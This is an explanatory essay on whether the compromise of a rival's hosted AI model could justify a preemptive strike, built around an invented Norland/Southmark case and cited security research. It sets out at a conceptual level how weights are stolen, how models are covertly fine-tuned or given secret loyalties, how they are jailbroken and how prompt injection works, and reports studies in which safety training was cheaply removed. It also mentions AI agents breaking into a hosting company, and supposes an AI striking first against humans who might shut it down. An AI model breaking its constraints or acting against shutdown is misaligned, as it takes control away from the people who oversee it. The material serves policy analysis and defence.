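# Which ways of compromising a rival's AI could justify a preemptive strike

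## What counts as compromising a rival's AI, and what counts as preemption?

A preemptive strike on an AI system is an attack, by hacking or physical force, that aims to disable the system before someone uses it to do serious damage. Writers on international security mostly discuss such strikes as a way to stop a rival state that is racing to build an AI powerful enough to let it dominate every other state. Rivals may also be tempted to strike a capable AI that a state or company has already built, and that they dislike but accept while its owner controls it. That control fails in some way if an outsider steals the AI, secretly retrains it, or finds a way to make it obey their commands. Whether the failure could justify force depends a good deal on the kind of failure.

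### Owner, intruder and threatened party

In an invented case, a company in a country called Norland trains a large AI model and runs it in a data centre outside the capital. Customers reach the model over the internet, and Norland's ministries use it to look for weaknesses in the national power grid. Southmark, a neighbouring country and old rival, dislikes this because the model could also find weaknesses in Southmark's grid. But Southmark tolerates it because the model refuses requests to attack anything, the company monitors who uses it, and Norland's leaders have their own reasons not to start a war. Then the intelligence service of a third country, hostile to Southmark, compromises the model.

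The company is the owner, the intelligence service is the intruder, and Southmark is the threatened party. Before the break-in, the model was a tolerable system, meaning one that Southmark disliked but accepted. Southmark accepted it partly because of how it behaved and partly because the owner controlled it. A compromise is an act by an intruder that undermines either that behavior or that control. If Norland's own government ordered the company to remove the model's refusals and use it against Southmark, Southmark would have a serious problem, but the order would not be a compromise because no intruder was involved.

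In this scenario, Southmark would be attacking the property of a company that someone else has just robbed or hacked, and that probably wants the intruder out as much as Southmark does. Discussions of strikes on AI usually concern a target state whose own ambitions are the problem.

Most of the literature casts states in the main roles. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, treat preventive war as something that the United States and China might wage over superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Burdette and Demelash, in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, ask whether the race could tempt states to fight, either to secure the advantages of such AI or to deny them to rivals. States are a natural choice for the party that strikes, but a less natural one for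 the owner. A few private laboratories do most of the development, as Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, observe, and those laboratories face state attackers that no single company can hold off. The experts whom they consulted ranked a national strategy for deterring state theft or sabotage of AI assets as the most important priority in the field. (Some of the authors work for firms that sell security services of the kind the paper recommends, which they disclose.)

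An AI agent, a model that acts through tools and accounts with little supervision, can also fill one of the roles. In 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite the investigations of that incident as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. In *Infinite Potential*, an exercise by the American research organisation RAND, participants played senior US officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and found that they needed above all to establish who was behind it. An AI might even attack its own owner. The experts in the study by Gekker and colleagues ranked research on AI systems that attack their own hosting infrastructure among the ten most cost-effective priorities. Rendall and colleagues think that a superintelligence could spread copies of itself over the internet,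 in which case the same model would be both the thief and what was stolen.

Rendall and colleagues go further and include AI among the parties that might strike first. Humans might fear that an AI was about to gain the upper hand, and the AI might expect humans to shut it down. Each side could then have a reason to strike first, even if both would rather cooperate. This is a conjecture about systems much more capable than the Norland model, but strategists reason the same way about first strikes between states.

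### How developers build and run a model

An intruder can interfere at several points in a model's life. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the process in stages. Developers first collect and clean an enormous body of text, images and other data. They then use it to train a neural network, which is a set of simple processing units connected in layers. Each connection has a strength, recorded as a number called a weight. When the network gets an example wrong, the training algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to improve its performance, and it repeats this over billions or trillions of examples.

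This first round, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a very large file of numbers, called weights. For practical purposes this file is the model, because anyone who has it and enough chips can run it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Bengio and colleagues. Copying the finished file costs a tiny fraction of that.

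After pre-training, developers fine-tune the model by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. They do this to make the model good at a particular job and to make it safer, for instance by training it to refuse requests for help with weapons. Fine-tuning changes the weights again but needs much less computing power than pre-training. Developers also save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training so that they can return to one if a round of training goes badly.

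Developers turn a finished model into a product by connecting it to other software, so Bengio and colleagues distinguish a "model" from a "system". GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other parts. The distinction matters for safeguards, the measures that limit what a model will do for its users. Training puts some safeguards into the weights, such as the tendency to refuse certain requests. Others are part of the surrounding system: filters that block harmful inputs and outputs, checks on who holds an account, and staff and software that watch for abuse. Someone who steals the weights gets the trained refusals but not the filters.

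Then the owner deploys the system. If the owner hosts it, as the Norland company does, users send in prompts and receive answers, and the weights stay on the owner's machines. Some developers instead publish the weights for anyone to download. Published weights can't meaningfully be stolen, so the cases that follow all assume a hosted model. After release, the owner fixes problems that come up in use and often fine-tunes the model further, so a live model's weights may change for ordinary reasons.

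Finally, many owners and customers turn models into agents. Bengio and colleagues define an AI agent as a system that pursues goals by carrying out complex tasks, using tools and interacting with its surroundings, with little or no human oversight. An agent might create files, act on websites or pass work to other agents. At Norland's grid operator, it might read fault reports and engineers' emails and then reset equipment, so what it reads directly affects what it does.

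### Four routes to a compromise

The intelligence service in the example could go about its work in four ways, and they differ in what they change.

An attacker could steal the weights of the Norland company's model. The original would be unchanged and customers would notice nothing, but a second copy would exist on machines the company doesn't control. In a related practice, distillation, a developer trains a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger one. An outsider who did this without permission would imitate the model's behaviour without obtaining its weights, so this isn't theft of weights in the strict sense.

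The intruder could instead leave the file in place and alter it. In covert fine-tuning, the intruder secretly trains the owner's model further. There is still only one copy, in the same data centre under the same name, but its weights have changed, so everyone who uses it is now using a different model. Bengio and colleagues use a broader term, tampering, for secret interference in a system's development that aims to influence its behaviour. The intruder might only weaken the model's refusals, or it might train in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve the intruder's interests that could go unnoticed until there is an occasion to act on it. In that case, neither Norland nor Southmark would necessarily know that anything was wrong. Rendall and colleagues raise the more general worry that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a clandestine cyberattack had already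 compromised it.

A jailbreak neither requires access to the model's weights nor changes them. The intruder signs up as a customer, or borrows a customer's account, and writes a prompt that gets the model to ignore its safeguards. The jailbreak affects only that exchange, and the model will still refuse a customer who asks for the same thing in the ordinary way. However, the intruder can reuse the prompt or publish it.

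In prompt injection, the intruder plants instructions in material that an agent will read while working, such as an email to Norland's grid operator, and the agent treats them as orders. People often confuse this with a jailbreak because both work through text. But the intruder in a jailbreak is the user, while here the user is an honest engineer whose agent is now following someone else's instructions. The weights are again untouched, and the intruder has altered what the agent reads.

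Real incidents may well combine these routes. A hijacked agent with the right permissions might copy out the weights, and a thief can fine-tune a stolen copy, though this isn't covert fine-tuning in the sense above because the owner's model doesn't change. The routes are still worth distinguishing because each leaves the owner with something different to repair.

### Preemption and prevention

Strategists distinguish two reasons for using force first. In preemption, a state strikes because it believes an attack is imminent, normally because it sees signs that the enemy is preparing. In prevention, it strikes against a danger it expects later, because it believes that conflict is coming anyway and that waiting will make it worse. Most scholars regard preventive war as a form of aggression. Preemption carries less stigma, so governments have an incentive to describe preventive strikes as preemptive.

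The debate over the 2002 US National Security Strategy was about what counts as preemption. Keller and Mitchell's *Hitting First* (2006) recounts that the document openly claimed the option of preventive attack. Some critics saw this as a reckless break with established doctrine, while other commentators thought it a timely adaptation of the long-accepted principle of preemptive self-defence.

By these definitions, the AI literature is almost entirely about prevention. One influential argument is called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), reconstructs it for the United States and China. In this version, China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops artificial superintelligence (ASI), and will therefore sabotage the American effort. China fears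 what the United States could do once it had ASI, not an imminent attack.

Rendall and colleagues see some reasons to doubt that states would fight such a war. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine a government attacking a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But Rendall and colleagues add that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and that leaders might do so again to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. A compromise weakens these doubts. Southmark's leaders don't need to believe in superintelligence to think that a hostile service has obtained a very good hacking tool, and a theft doesn't look harmless.

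Whether force by Southmark would count as preemption depends on how close the attack is. If the intelligence service has stolen the weights and may do something with them next year, using force now would be prevention. If Southmark's spies learn that the service plans to use its copy tonight to black out Southmark's cities, force would be preemption, provided it was aimed at stopping that attack. If hijacked agents are already switching off substations, Southmark is under attack and force would be defence, though it might also preempt a second wave. In all three cases, any imminent danger comes from the intruder, but the data centre belongs to the owner. Imminence is only one part of the test for striking, and the law sets its own limits.

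### What a strike could consist of

A strike is a cyber or physical attack meant to disable an AI system or the computers that run it. The mildest kind is covert cyber sabotage, in which the attacker corrupts files or spoils a training run in a way that the victims might mistake for a fault. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists other methods that countries could use against each other's projects: poisoning training data on the internet, interfering with a data centre's power supply or the manufacture of chips, and attacking data centres with conventional weapons. IAPS mentions physical strikes on energy infrastructure as well as on the computers.

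Some of these methods fit a compromise better than others. Poisoned data and missing chips mainly hinder a model that has yet to be trained, whereas the Norland model is already running. Cutting the power or bombing the building would affect existing machines, but it is also far more provocative. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* notes that destroying data centres would be a dramatic escalation from present relations between the United States and China, and that even past sabotage has typically taken place in wartime.

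The same agenda treats sabotage as a means of deterrence, which requires clear red lines and a rival that weighs costs and benefits as expected. Deterrence works by influencing choices, and Norland's company did not choose to be robbed. A threat made beforehand could at most have pushed it to guard the model better.

Measures short of a strike count as containment. These include the company restoring an earlier checkpoint, closing an account or taking the whole service offline, even at Southmark's request. If Southmark's hackers break in and take the service offline themselves, that is a strike, even if nobody is hurt and the service is back by the evening.

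### Lasting compromise and lasting harm

A compromise and its effects can last for different lengths of time. Suppose an injected email hijacks the grid operator's agent, and an engineer notices after an hour and ends the compromise by revoking the agent's access. But Norland's grid also supplies a border town in Southmark, and in that hour the agent burned out the transformers that feed the town's hospital. Patients have died, and restoring the agent from a checkpoint cannot undo that. A compromise can also last for a decade without having hurt anybody so far, as when a thief keeps the stolen weights on a disk for ten years and never runs them.

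Both durations matter when deciding whether to use force. The length of the compromise determines how much time there is to act and whether there is still anything to act against, and the permanence of the harm determines how damaging it would be to wait.

A compromise is durable if it persists after the owner has discovered it and done what it can to remove it. Time before the discovery doesn't count. If a secret loyalty goes unnoticed for two years and the company removes it within a day of finding it, the compromise is not durable in this sense, although Southmark was exposed to it for the whole two years.

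## When does a rival's compromised AI give a reason to strike?

A lasting compromise gives Southmark cause for worry, but not yet a reason to attack a neighbour that has done nothing wrong. Political scientists have a standard explanation of why states attack rivals that haven't harmed them, and much of it applies to a compromised AI.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so two governments that can foresee how a war would end should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon asked why they sometimes fail to in "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995). One of his answers was that a state can't always commit to keeping the settlement. Robert Powell developed this answer in "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006).

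Suppose Norland and Southmark both claim a river valley worth 100 to each of them. If they fought over it today, each would have an even chance of winning, and the war would cost each side 10. Each can therefore expect 40 from fighting (half of 100, less 10), and both would do better to split the valley equally. But Norland is rearming, and by next year it will have a nine-in-ten chance of winning. War would then be worth 80 to Norland and nothing to Southmark, so Norland would reopen the settlement and refuse to take less than 80. Southmark attacks now because it can expect 40 from fighting today and would get at most 20 by waiting.

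Norland would gladly promise today to leave the equal split alone, because a war today is worth only 40 to it. But both governments know that nothing will stop Norland from breaking the promise next year. Neither has misjudged the other's strength or lied about its own. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites Powell's article as the standard example of how a shift in power can lead to war even when both states have complete information.

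### Power shifts and type shifts

Patell and Guest apply this reasoning to a future in which the United States develops very powerful AI well before anyone else. Other governments might fear that the United States would then threaten their survival as states, and might attack beforehand to prevent this. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince these governments that it would not threaten their survival.

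One obstacle is the shift in power. A penalty that looks severe today might not trouble a country that AI had made far richer and stronger than any other. A second, which Patell and Guest call the "type shift" problem, is that a state's intentions can change. In game theory, a player's type is a set of characteristics that the other players can't observe. Here it means how much the United States would want to exploit overwhelming power over its rivals. In the standard models, a state's type is fixed, but governments change, and so do the aims of the people in them. Rivals may also suspect that the prospect of dominance will make a government more aggressive.

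The paper's appendices model this as a game between two states, A and B. Chance first determines whether A is restrained or aggressive, and only A knows which. A then sends a signal, such as a public pledge that it would lose heavily by breaking. B sees the signal and decides whether to attack. If B doesn't attack, A acquires overwhelming power and chooses whether to exploit it. Patell and Guest show that a pledge can keep the peace if A would lose at least as much by breaking it as an aggressive A could gain from domination. Both types then make the pledge and keep it, so B doesn't need to know which type it faces.

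In the last appendix, A's type can change after it has made the pledge. Let s be the chance that a restrained A turns aggressive, W the loss to B from attacking now, and V the larger loss to B from being dominated by A. B loses W for certain if it attacks and s × V on average if it holds off, so it refrains only if s is no greater than W/V. If W is 10 and V is 100, B attacks once it thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that A will turn aggressive. If V is 1,000, a chance of just over one in a hundred is enough.

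This result depends on an unstated assumption that a state which turns aggressive will exploit its power. Elsewhere in the same model, an aggressive state keeps its pledge if the penalty for breaking it is large enough. A change of type should therefore matter only if the new leaders have more to gain from domination, or less to fear from the penalty, than was assumed when the pledge was made. Patell and Guest note that the penalty may no longer be enough to bind A when the time comes. That may well be true of a new government, but a change of government doesn't guarantee it.

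### A type shift caused by an outsider

When the foreign intelligence service compromises the Norland model, Southmark faces something very like a type shift, because the model, or a copy of it, now serves people with different intentions. This may happen overnight, whereas a government's aims usually take months or years to change.

Norland's promise not to use the model against Southmark doesn't help here, even if Norland meant it and is still keeping it. The penalties that made the promise believable, such as losing allies and trade, deter Norland, but the intelligence service would lose nothing by attacking. So the assumption that the pledge no longer binds whoever controls the AI, which looked doubtful for a change of government, holds for an intruder from the start.

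A stronger pledge wouldn't change this. Patell and Guest discuss escrow, in which a state hands over assets that it forfeits if it breaks its commitment. Norland could agree to forfeit a large sum if anyone stole the model. The company would then guard the weights more carefully, which would help somewhat, but the escrow wouldn't constrain a thief who still managed to steal them.

Technical promises have a similar weakness. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into a model's specification, the developer's document on how the model should behave, and then training the model to comply. But they point out that anyone with access to the weights can cheaply undo training that makes a model refuse requests. A state might therefore have to prove both that the original model would refuse to help and that nobody had altered it since. Patell and Guest have in mind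 a government that cheats, but an intruder could also undo the training. If Norland let Southmark's engineers inspect the model in March, they would learn little about a copy that someone stole and retrained in April.

In other ways, a compromise is less alarming than the shift that Patell and Guest describe. Norland would probably like to regain control of its model, whereas a government that has turned aggressive won't help its rivals reverse the change. The stakes are also lower. In their game, V stands for the worst thing that could happen to B, the loss of its sovereignty, while the Norland model could black out cities. If a blackout would do Southmark 100 units of harm and a war with Norland would do it 60, then by the same formula Southmark should hold off unless it thinks a blackout is at least 60 per cent likely.

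Fearon himself doubts that AI will threaten the survival of the strongest states. His chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a 2025 collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks. He argues that a country with AGI still couldn't safely invade or coerce a nuclear-armed state whose forces are properly arranged, because that state could answer with nuclear threats. If he is right, there is less reason to take extreme measures to stop a rival from getting AGI first. He worries more that AGI could help individuals and small groups make chemical or biological weapons. This is closer to the danger from a theft, since a stolen model could end up with people who have no territory to retaliate against. His argument about nuclear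 deterrence also offers Southmark little reassurance if it has no nuclear weapons.

### How likely states are to attack

The commitment problem explains why a state might be tempted to attack, but states often resist the temptation. Burdette and Demelash set out a framework for judging how strong it would be in a race for AGI. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his newsletter on AI research, quotes its four variables:

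- what kind of shift in the balance of power the state expects
- how well the available forms of preventive attack would work
- what they would cost
- whether the state thinks conflict with the rival is inevitable, either as a war or as extortionate demands once the rival is stronger

According to the passages Clark quotes, the risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will rapidly bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, and that the first country to build it will keep its lead. Clark infers that the risk falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because a country that is behind would feel it had time to catch up.

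Some of this applies more strongly to a theft than to a race. An AI that is good at finding weaknesses in power grids can be dangerous before it spreads through anyone's economy, and a thief with enough chips could start using it within days. But stealing one model doesn't give the thief a permanent lead, because the copy is only as good as what Norland had that day, and Norland and others will go on to build better models.

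Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which these pressures might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, but that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The revised version of their study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both findings. These findings are judgements based on reasoning about scenarios, because there are no past AGI races from which to calculate a frequency.

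If Norland's stolen model were the only one of its kind, the finding about monopolies would apply to Norland, the state with a monopoly to preserve, and the obvious target would be the thief. Southmark never had the monopoly and might even see some advantage in Norland losing it, if the thief were not an enemy. Southmark would have the stronger of the two motives only if it led the field itself and the theft allowed a hostile state to catch up.

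Burdette and Demelash also recommend making attacks less attractive by spreading AI development over many well-protected data centres, so that no single strike could stop it. This makes sense against a rival's missiles but may help less against theft, because each additional site that holds the weights is another place to steal them from.

Karl Mueller, in another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that starting a war takes both a motive and a failure of deterrence, meaning that leaders must decide that force would serve them well despite the risks. He stresses that this decision depends on what leaders believe about AI, whether or not they are right. If Southmark's government had badly overestimated the danger, it could therefore have a motive to strike without a good reason.

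### A simple model of the choice

A short calculation illustrates what a good reason to strike would have to look like. Its numbers are invented for the Norland case, and it doesn't come from any of the works above.

Southmark's spies report that an intruder has compromised the Norland model. Let q be the chance that the report is true. If it is true and nobody acts, Southmark has a chance p of suffering a loss of size L. Containment, such as closing accounts or restoring a checkpoint, removes a share c of that risk. A strike removes a share e of the remaining risk. Its downsides for Southmark, from the hackers' time to the chance of a wider war, total K.

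With containment alone, Southmark's expected loss is q × p × (1 − c) × L. If it strikes as well, the remaining risk shrinks by the share e, but Southmark pays K, and it pays K even if the report was false. So a strike beats containment alone when

q × e × p × (1 − c) × L > K

If the report is certain to be true, the owner can do nothing to contain the AI, and the strike is sure to work, then q and e are 1, c is 0, and the condition becomes p × L > K. State B attacks under the same condition in Patell and Guest's last appendix, which uses different letters. Burdette and Demelash use four variables. The expected shift in power and the inevitability of conflict affect p and L, the effectiveness of an attack is e, and its cost is K. None of the four corresponds to c, because a state that is deliberately racing for AGI doesn't want to contain its own project.

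Take q as 0.8, p as 0.2, L as 100 and K as 5. The table gives results for two kinds of compromise.

| Case | c | e | Expected loss that a strike averts | Worth a cost of 5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theft of weights, strike likely to miss copies | 0.1 | 0.3 | 4.3 | No |
| Theft of weights, strike likely to find most copies | 0.1 | 0.6 | 8.6 | Yes |
| Covert fine-tuning, owner unaware | 0.2 | 0.8 | 10.2 | Yes |
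| Covert fine-tuning, owner told | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.3 | No |

For theft, c is low because Norland can't recall a file on someone else's machines. Whether Southmark has a reason to strike then depends on e, how much of the danger a strike would remove, and the break-even value is about 0.35. Southmark would have to be fairly confident of finding the copies, or at least the computers the thief needs to run them.

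For covert fine-tuning, e is high because the altered model sits in a data centre whose location everyone knows. While Norland is unaware of the tampering, Southmark can reduce the risk only a little by itself, for instance by disconnecting its own grid from Norland's. A strike looks better in this case than in any of the others, but telling Norland is a much better option. If Southmark strikes without telling Norland, its expected loss is about 7.6 (2.6 from the remaining danger plus 5 for the strike). If it tells Norland and doesn't strike, its expected loss is 1.6, so the high figure in the third row is a reason to tell Norland.

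Southmark might not want to warn Norland, because a warning could expose the spy who supplied the report or reach a company insider who did the tampering. Norland might also refuse to believe its old rival. Each of these would lower c, and by the same calculation a strike becomes worthwhile once c falls below about 0.6.

The results are also sensitive to K, and 5 is a low figure for an attack on a neighbour. If a war with Norland would be ten times as bad as the blackout, a one-in-two-hundred chance of starting one would by itself bring K to 5. Once K passes 10.2, a strike is the worse choice in all four cases. If Southmark's hackers could disable the model secretly and K were only 1, a strike would be the better choice in all four, including the one in which Norland already knows about the problem and is fixing it. Mueller makes the same point about preventive attacks, arguing that an attacker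 with little to lose has little reason not to try, even with a tiny chance of success. The people who propose a secret operation are unlikely to dwell on what happens if the other side discovers it, so governments should be suspicious of low estimates of K.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats a strike as a single decision that brings Southmark a fixed loss. In practice, Norland may hit back and Southmark may respond, so the final loss may depend on choices that neither government has yet made. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, studies how such choices interact through a series of games between the United States and China. In the simplest game, both countries would see the most economic growth if they cooperated, but each does best by sabotaging the other whatever the other does, so both end up worse off. Adding the option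 of preemptive strikes makes the situation less stable. Root also finds that shared dangers, such as misuse and proliferation of AI, could create conditions for the two countries to cooperate to stop AI from spreading. Theft by a third party is such a danger, since the thief might use the stolen AI against Norland as easily as against Southmark.

A strike also sets a precedent, which may do more harm than the strike itself. Other governments would learn that they may attack a company's data centre because someone else has hacked it. Companies would have a strong motive to hide break-ins, since admitting to one could get them bombed. Containment works best when owners find compromises quickly and report them, so one successful strike could make the next compromise harder to contain.

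The model also leaves out the option of waiting for better information. For the theft in the second row of the table, striking now brings an average net gain of 3.6. Suppose another week of spying would show for certain whether the report was true. Southmark would then strike only if it was true, for a net gain of 5.8 in eight cases out of ten, or 4.6 on average. Waiting is better unless the delay has more than about a one-in-five chance of making the strike useless.

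The model also leaves out how a strike could interfere with containment. If Southmark cuts the power to Norland's data centre, the company's engineers can't inspect the model or work out what the intruder did to it. L and K also count only Southmark's losses, so they exclude harm to patients in a Norland hospital that relies on the same power supply. That harm would matter a great deal to whether the strike was right. Whether the strike would be lawful is a separate question, which depends on whether force is necessary and how imminent the attack is.

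Nobody could measure p or q to one decimal place in a real crisis, so the calculation is mainly useful for showing which facts would change the answer.

### Four questions for each route

Some of the quantities depend mostly on the two countries and on how capable the AI is. However the intruder got hold of the model, L is larger if it can black out a country than if it can only write convincing spam. The other quantities vary a good deal with the intruder's route, and they lead to four questions.

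A small risk can add up if it persists. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that a thief will use stolen weights against Southmark, the chance over ten years is about 18 per cent, close to the 0.2 in the example. A compromise that ends within a day has to be far more dangerous while it lasts to reach the same total. But a danger spread over ten years also leaves plenty of time to try something other than force.

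Whether the owner can still end the compromise (c) changed the result in the table more than anything else. This may depend on whether anyone has told the owner about it, as it did with covert fine-tuning. It can also depend on the owner's competence and on whether Southmark believes what the owner reports back.

The case for a strike depends partly on whether it would reach the danger. A strike on Norland's data centre is useless if the danger is a file in another country, and may be little better if the danger has already spread. In RAND's exercise on a worldwide attack by rogue AI agents, many participants thought that if an AI was behind the attack, an effective response might be nearly impossible because the agents had got into so many systems.

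The threatened party may not be able to learn the facts in time. Michael Mazarr raises this doubt about strikes on AI projects in general in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (2026), where he criticises mutual assured AI malfunction, the scheme of deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed. He argues that intelligence about a rival's progress is unlikely to be reliable enough to justify starting a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. A compromise is a definite event, so Southmark would have a clearer threshold than a state that is watching a race. But the evidence may well be worse, because a rival's new data centres are hard to hide, whereas an intruder tries to leave no trace and might even plant false evidence to provoke Southmark into attacking Norland.

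## What does a thief gain from stolen weights, and can the theft be undone?

Suppose the intelligence service steals the Norland company's weights, and the company finds out the next morning. Its engineers can close the gap that let the thief in, replace every password and rebuild the servers from clean backups, but the stolen copy will still work just as well. Theft is therefore the clearest case of a durable compromise.

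### Why nobody can recall the copy

Most of what researchers know about weights in other people's hands comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, which it hosts, then restored the previous version after outside evaluators found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It cannot do this for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than three million times a month. Websites can remove a model, which deters casual users, but Bengio and colleagues point out that a determined person can still get it from someone who kept a copy.

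After a theft, unlike after publication, only one party has the copy at first, and it may want to keep others from getting it. *Why Steal Model Weights?*, an informal blog post by Banerjee, considers what a thief might do with the copy. A state might sell the model to another state for $100 million or more, though Banerjee doubts it would be worth that much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. Activists might publish it on principle. States probably wouldn't, because revealing the theft would damage their diplomatic relations. There may therefore be only a few copies for some time, but Norland can't count them. If the thief later agrees to delete the file, nobody can check that every copy is gone.

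The owner can at least make a stolen copy easier to recognise. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, hid a signature in one layer of a model's weights, large enough to record which server held the file and when. The signature survived a round of ordinary fine-tuning, but they didn't test it against deliberate attempts to remove it. A signature like this could help Norland prove where a copy came from, but it wouldn't stop the thief from using the copy.

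### What happens to the safeguards

A thief gets the model's trained refusals but not the filters and monitoring around it, and the company can't cut off the access of a thief who runs the model on their own machines. How much the refusals protect against misuse depends on whether they survive further training by the thief.

Safeguards trained into a model's weights have not held up well so far. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a large model from Meta, with less than $200 of computing. That model dates from 2023, and researchers have since proposed dozens of defences against this kind of tampering. Their developers often report that the defences withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training. When other researchers run the attacks, according to Casper and colleagues,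 the best defences last several hundred steps. An attacker might need only minutes and tens of dollars to break even a defence that lasted thousands of steps.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, tested 21 open-weight models against nine forms of tampering, trying many settings for each. They counted a result only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general exam, since a compliant model that has lost much of its ability is little use to an attacker. They then scored the model's answers to dangerous requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more willing, specific and convincing help. For every model, including five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74.

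Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, studied what happens if the attacker keeps training. Some of the defences they studied try to make harmful training ineffective, while others try to make it wreck the model's general ability. They applied six defences to four models and attacked each combination at three learning rates. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at the start. On one model, at the highest learning rate, the harmfulness of the defended versions ended up almost the same as that of the undefended one. However, one defence kept harmfulness low on one of the four models, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's other abilities.

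Zloczower and colleagues attribute the weakness to the order in which the developer and the attacker act. The developer must choose a defence before releasing the weights, and can only guess how an attacker will behave. The attacker sees the result and can train for as long as it likes. The same holds for a theft, except that the Norland company never meant to release the weights and may not have prepared any such defence.

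Most of the models in these tests are small, and the leading closed models weren't among them. But keeping a model closed doesn't seem to make its safety training any more robust. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also describes how Zhan and colleagues removed a closed model's protections through the fine-tuning service its developer offered to customers.

Filtering the training data is more promising, because the model then never learns the dangerous material. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which this was ten times more effective against hostile fine-tuning than defences added later. Casper and colleagues think it works best for whole fields of science or engineering, but report mixed results even there. A model that wasn't trained on a subject can also still answer questions about it if somebody supplies the right textbook. Hacking is especially hard to filter out,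 because finding a weakness to repair takes much the same knowledge as finding one to exploit. Norland's ministries use the model to look for weaknesses in their own grid, so the company can't remove the ability that Southmark fears without making the product worse.

Southmark should therefore plan for a stolen model that refuses nothing. A thief could also use the Norland weights to develop jailbreaks in private, then use them on the live service. Bengio and colleagues note a related risk with open weights, which attackers may be able to use to find flaws in similar closed models without the owner monitoring them.

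### What the thief still lacks

A thief needs chips to use the stolen weights. Brown and colleagues model the theft of a system the size of GPT-4, which they assume has 1.8 trillion weights. At two bytes each, the weights take up 3.6 terabytes. Chips made for AI data centres have roughly 80 to 290 gigabytes of memory each, so holding one working copy takes between 13 and 45 of them. Most states and some criminal groups could buy that many chips, which is far fewer than the tens of thousands needed to train a leading model.

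A shortage of chips is more likely to limit how widely a thief uses the model than to prevent its use. One copy can handle a number of requests at once, which may be enough for a team of skilled hackers planning a single attack on Southmark's grid. Running thousands of agents day and night against every company in the country would take a data centre, which few countries could spare. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gives the United States about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China 14 per cent, leaving 12 per cent for everyone else. Banerjee adds that a state with few chips couldn't make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because the original developer could always undercut it, but this wouldn't deter an intelligence service that wants to black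 out a city.

The stolen weights don't include instructions for building the next model. According to a RAND report on protecting algorithmic insights, the techniques and design know-how behind AI progress are scattered across code, documents, conversations and engineers' heads. Banerjee thinks the weights show how a model is laid out and not much else, though a thief who got far enough to take them has probably taken many of the company's other secrets too. A thief without good engineers of its own can't keep up as the company improves its version.

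### How long the advantage lasts

The thief's lead over everyone else therefore shrinks from the first day, and it ends once anyone can download an equally good model for free. The lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones roughly measures how long the lead lasts. Epoch AI, a research organisation, put this lag at about four months in May 2026. For cyber tasks, the UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months in July 2026. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gives it as "only several months", while Bengio and colleagues, using 2025 data, put it at less than a year.

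The few months before open-weight models catch up are short compared with the ten years a thief might keep the file. At the earlier figure of 2 per cent a year, the risk over ten years is about 18 per cent. But if open-weight models catch up after six months, the thief could from then on do as much damage with a free download. Even if Southmark could delete every stolen copy on the day of the theft, it would avert only the risk from the first six months, which is about 1 per cent.

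Bengio and colleagues call this kind of quantity marginal risk, meaning the danger that a model's release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. They warn that it is hard to estimate and that a series of small increases can add up to a large one.

The 1 per cent figure could be too low for several reasons. A model that matches another on tests may be worse in practice, so the real lag could be longer than the measured one. The developers of open-weight models might stop publishing their best work, or governments might forbid it. The Norland company might also have been holding back a model well ahead of anything on the market, which would extend the thief's lead. Banerjee sees decent value in stealing an unreleased model if the model speeds up AI research. A thief with enough chips and engineers could use it to build something better, and the thief's lead might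 not fade at all.

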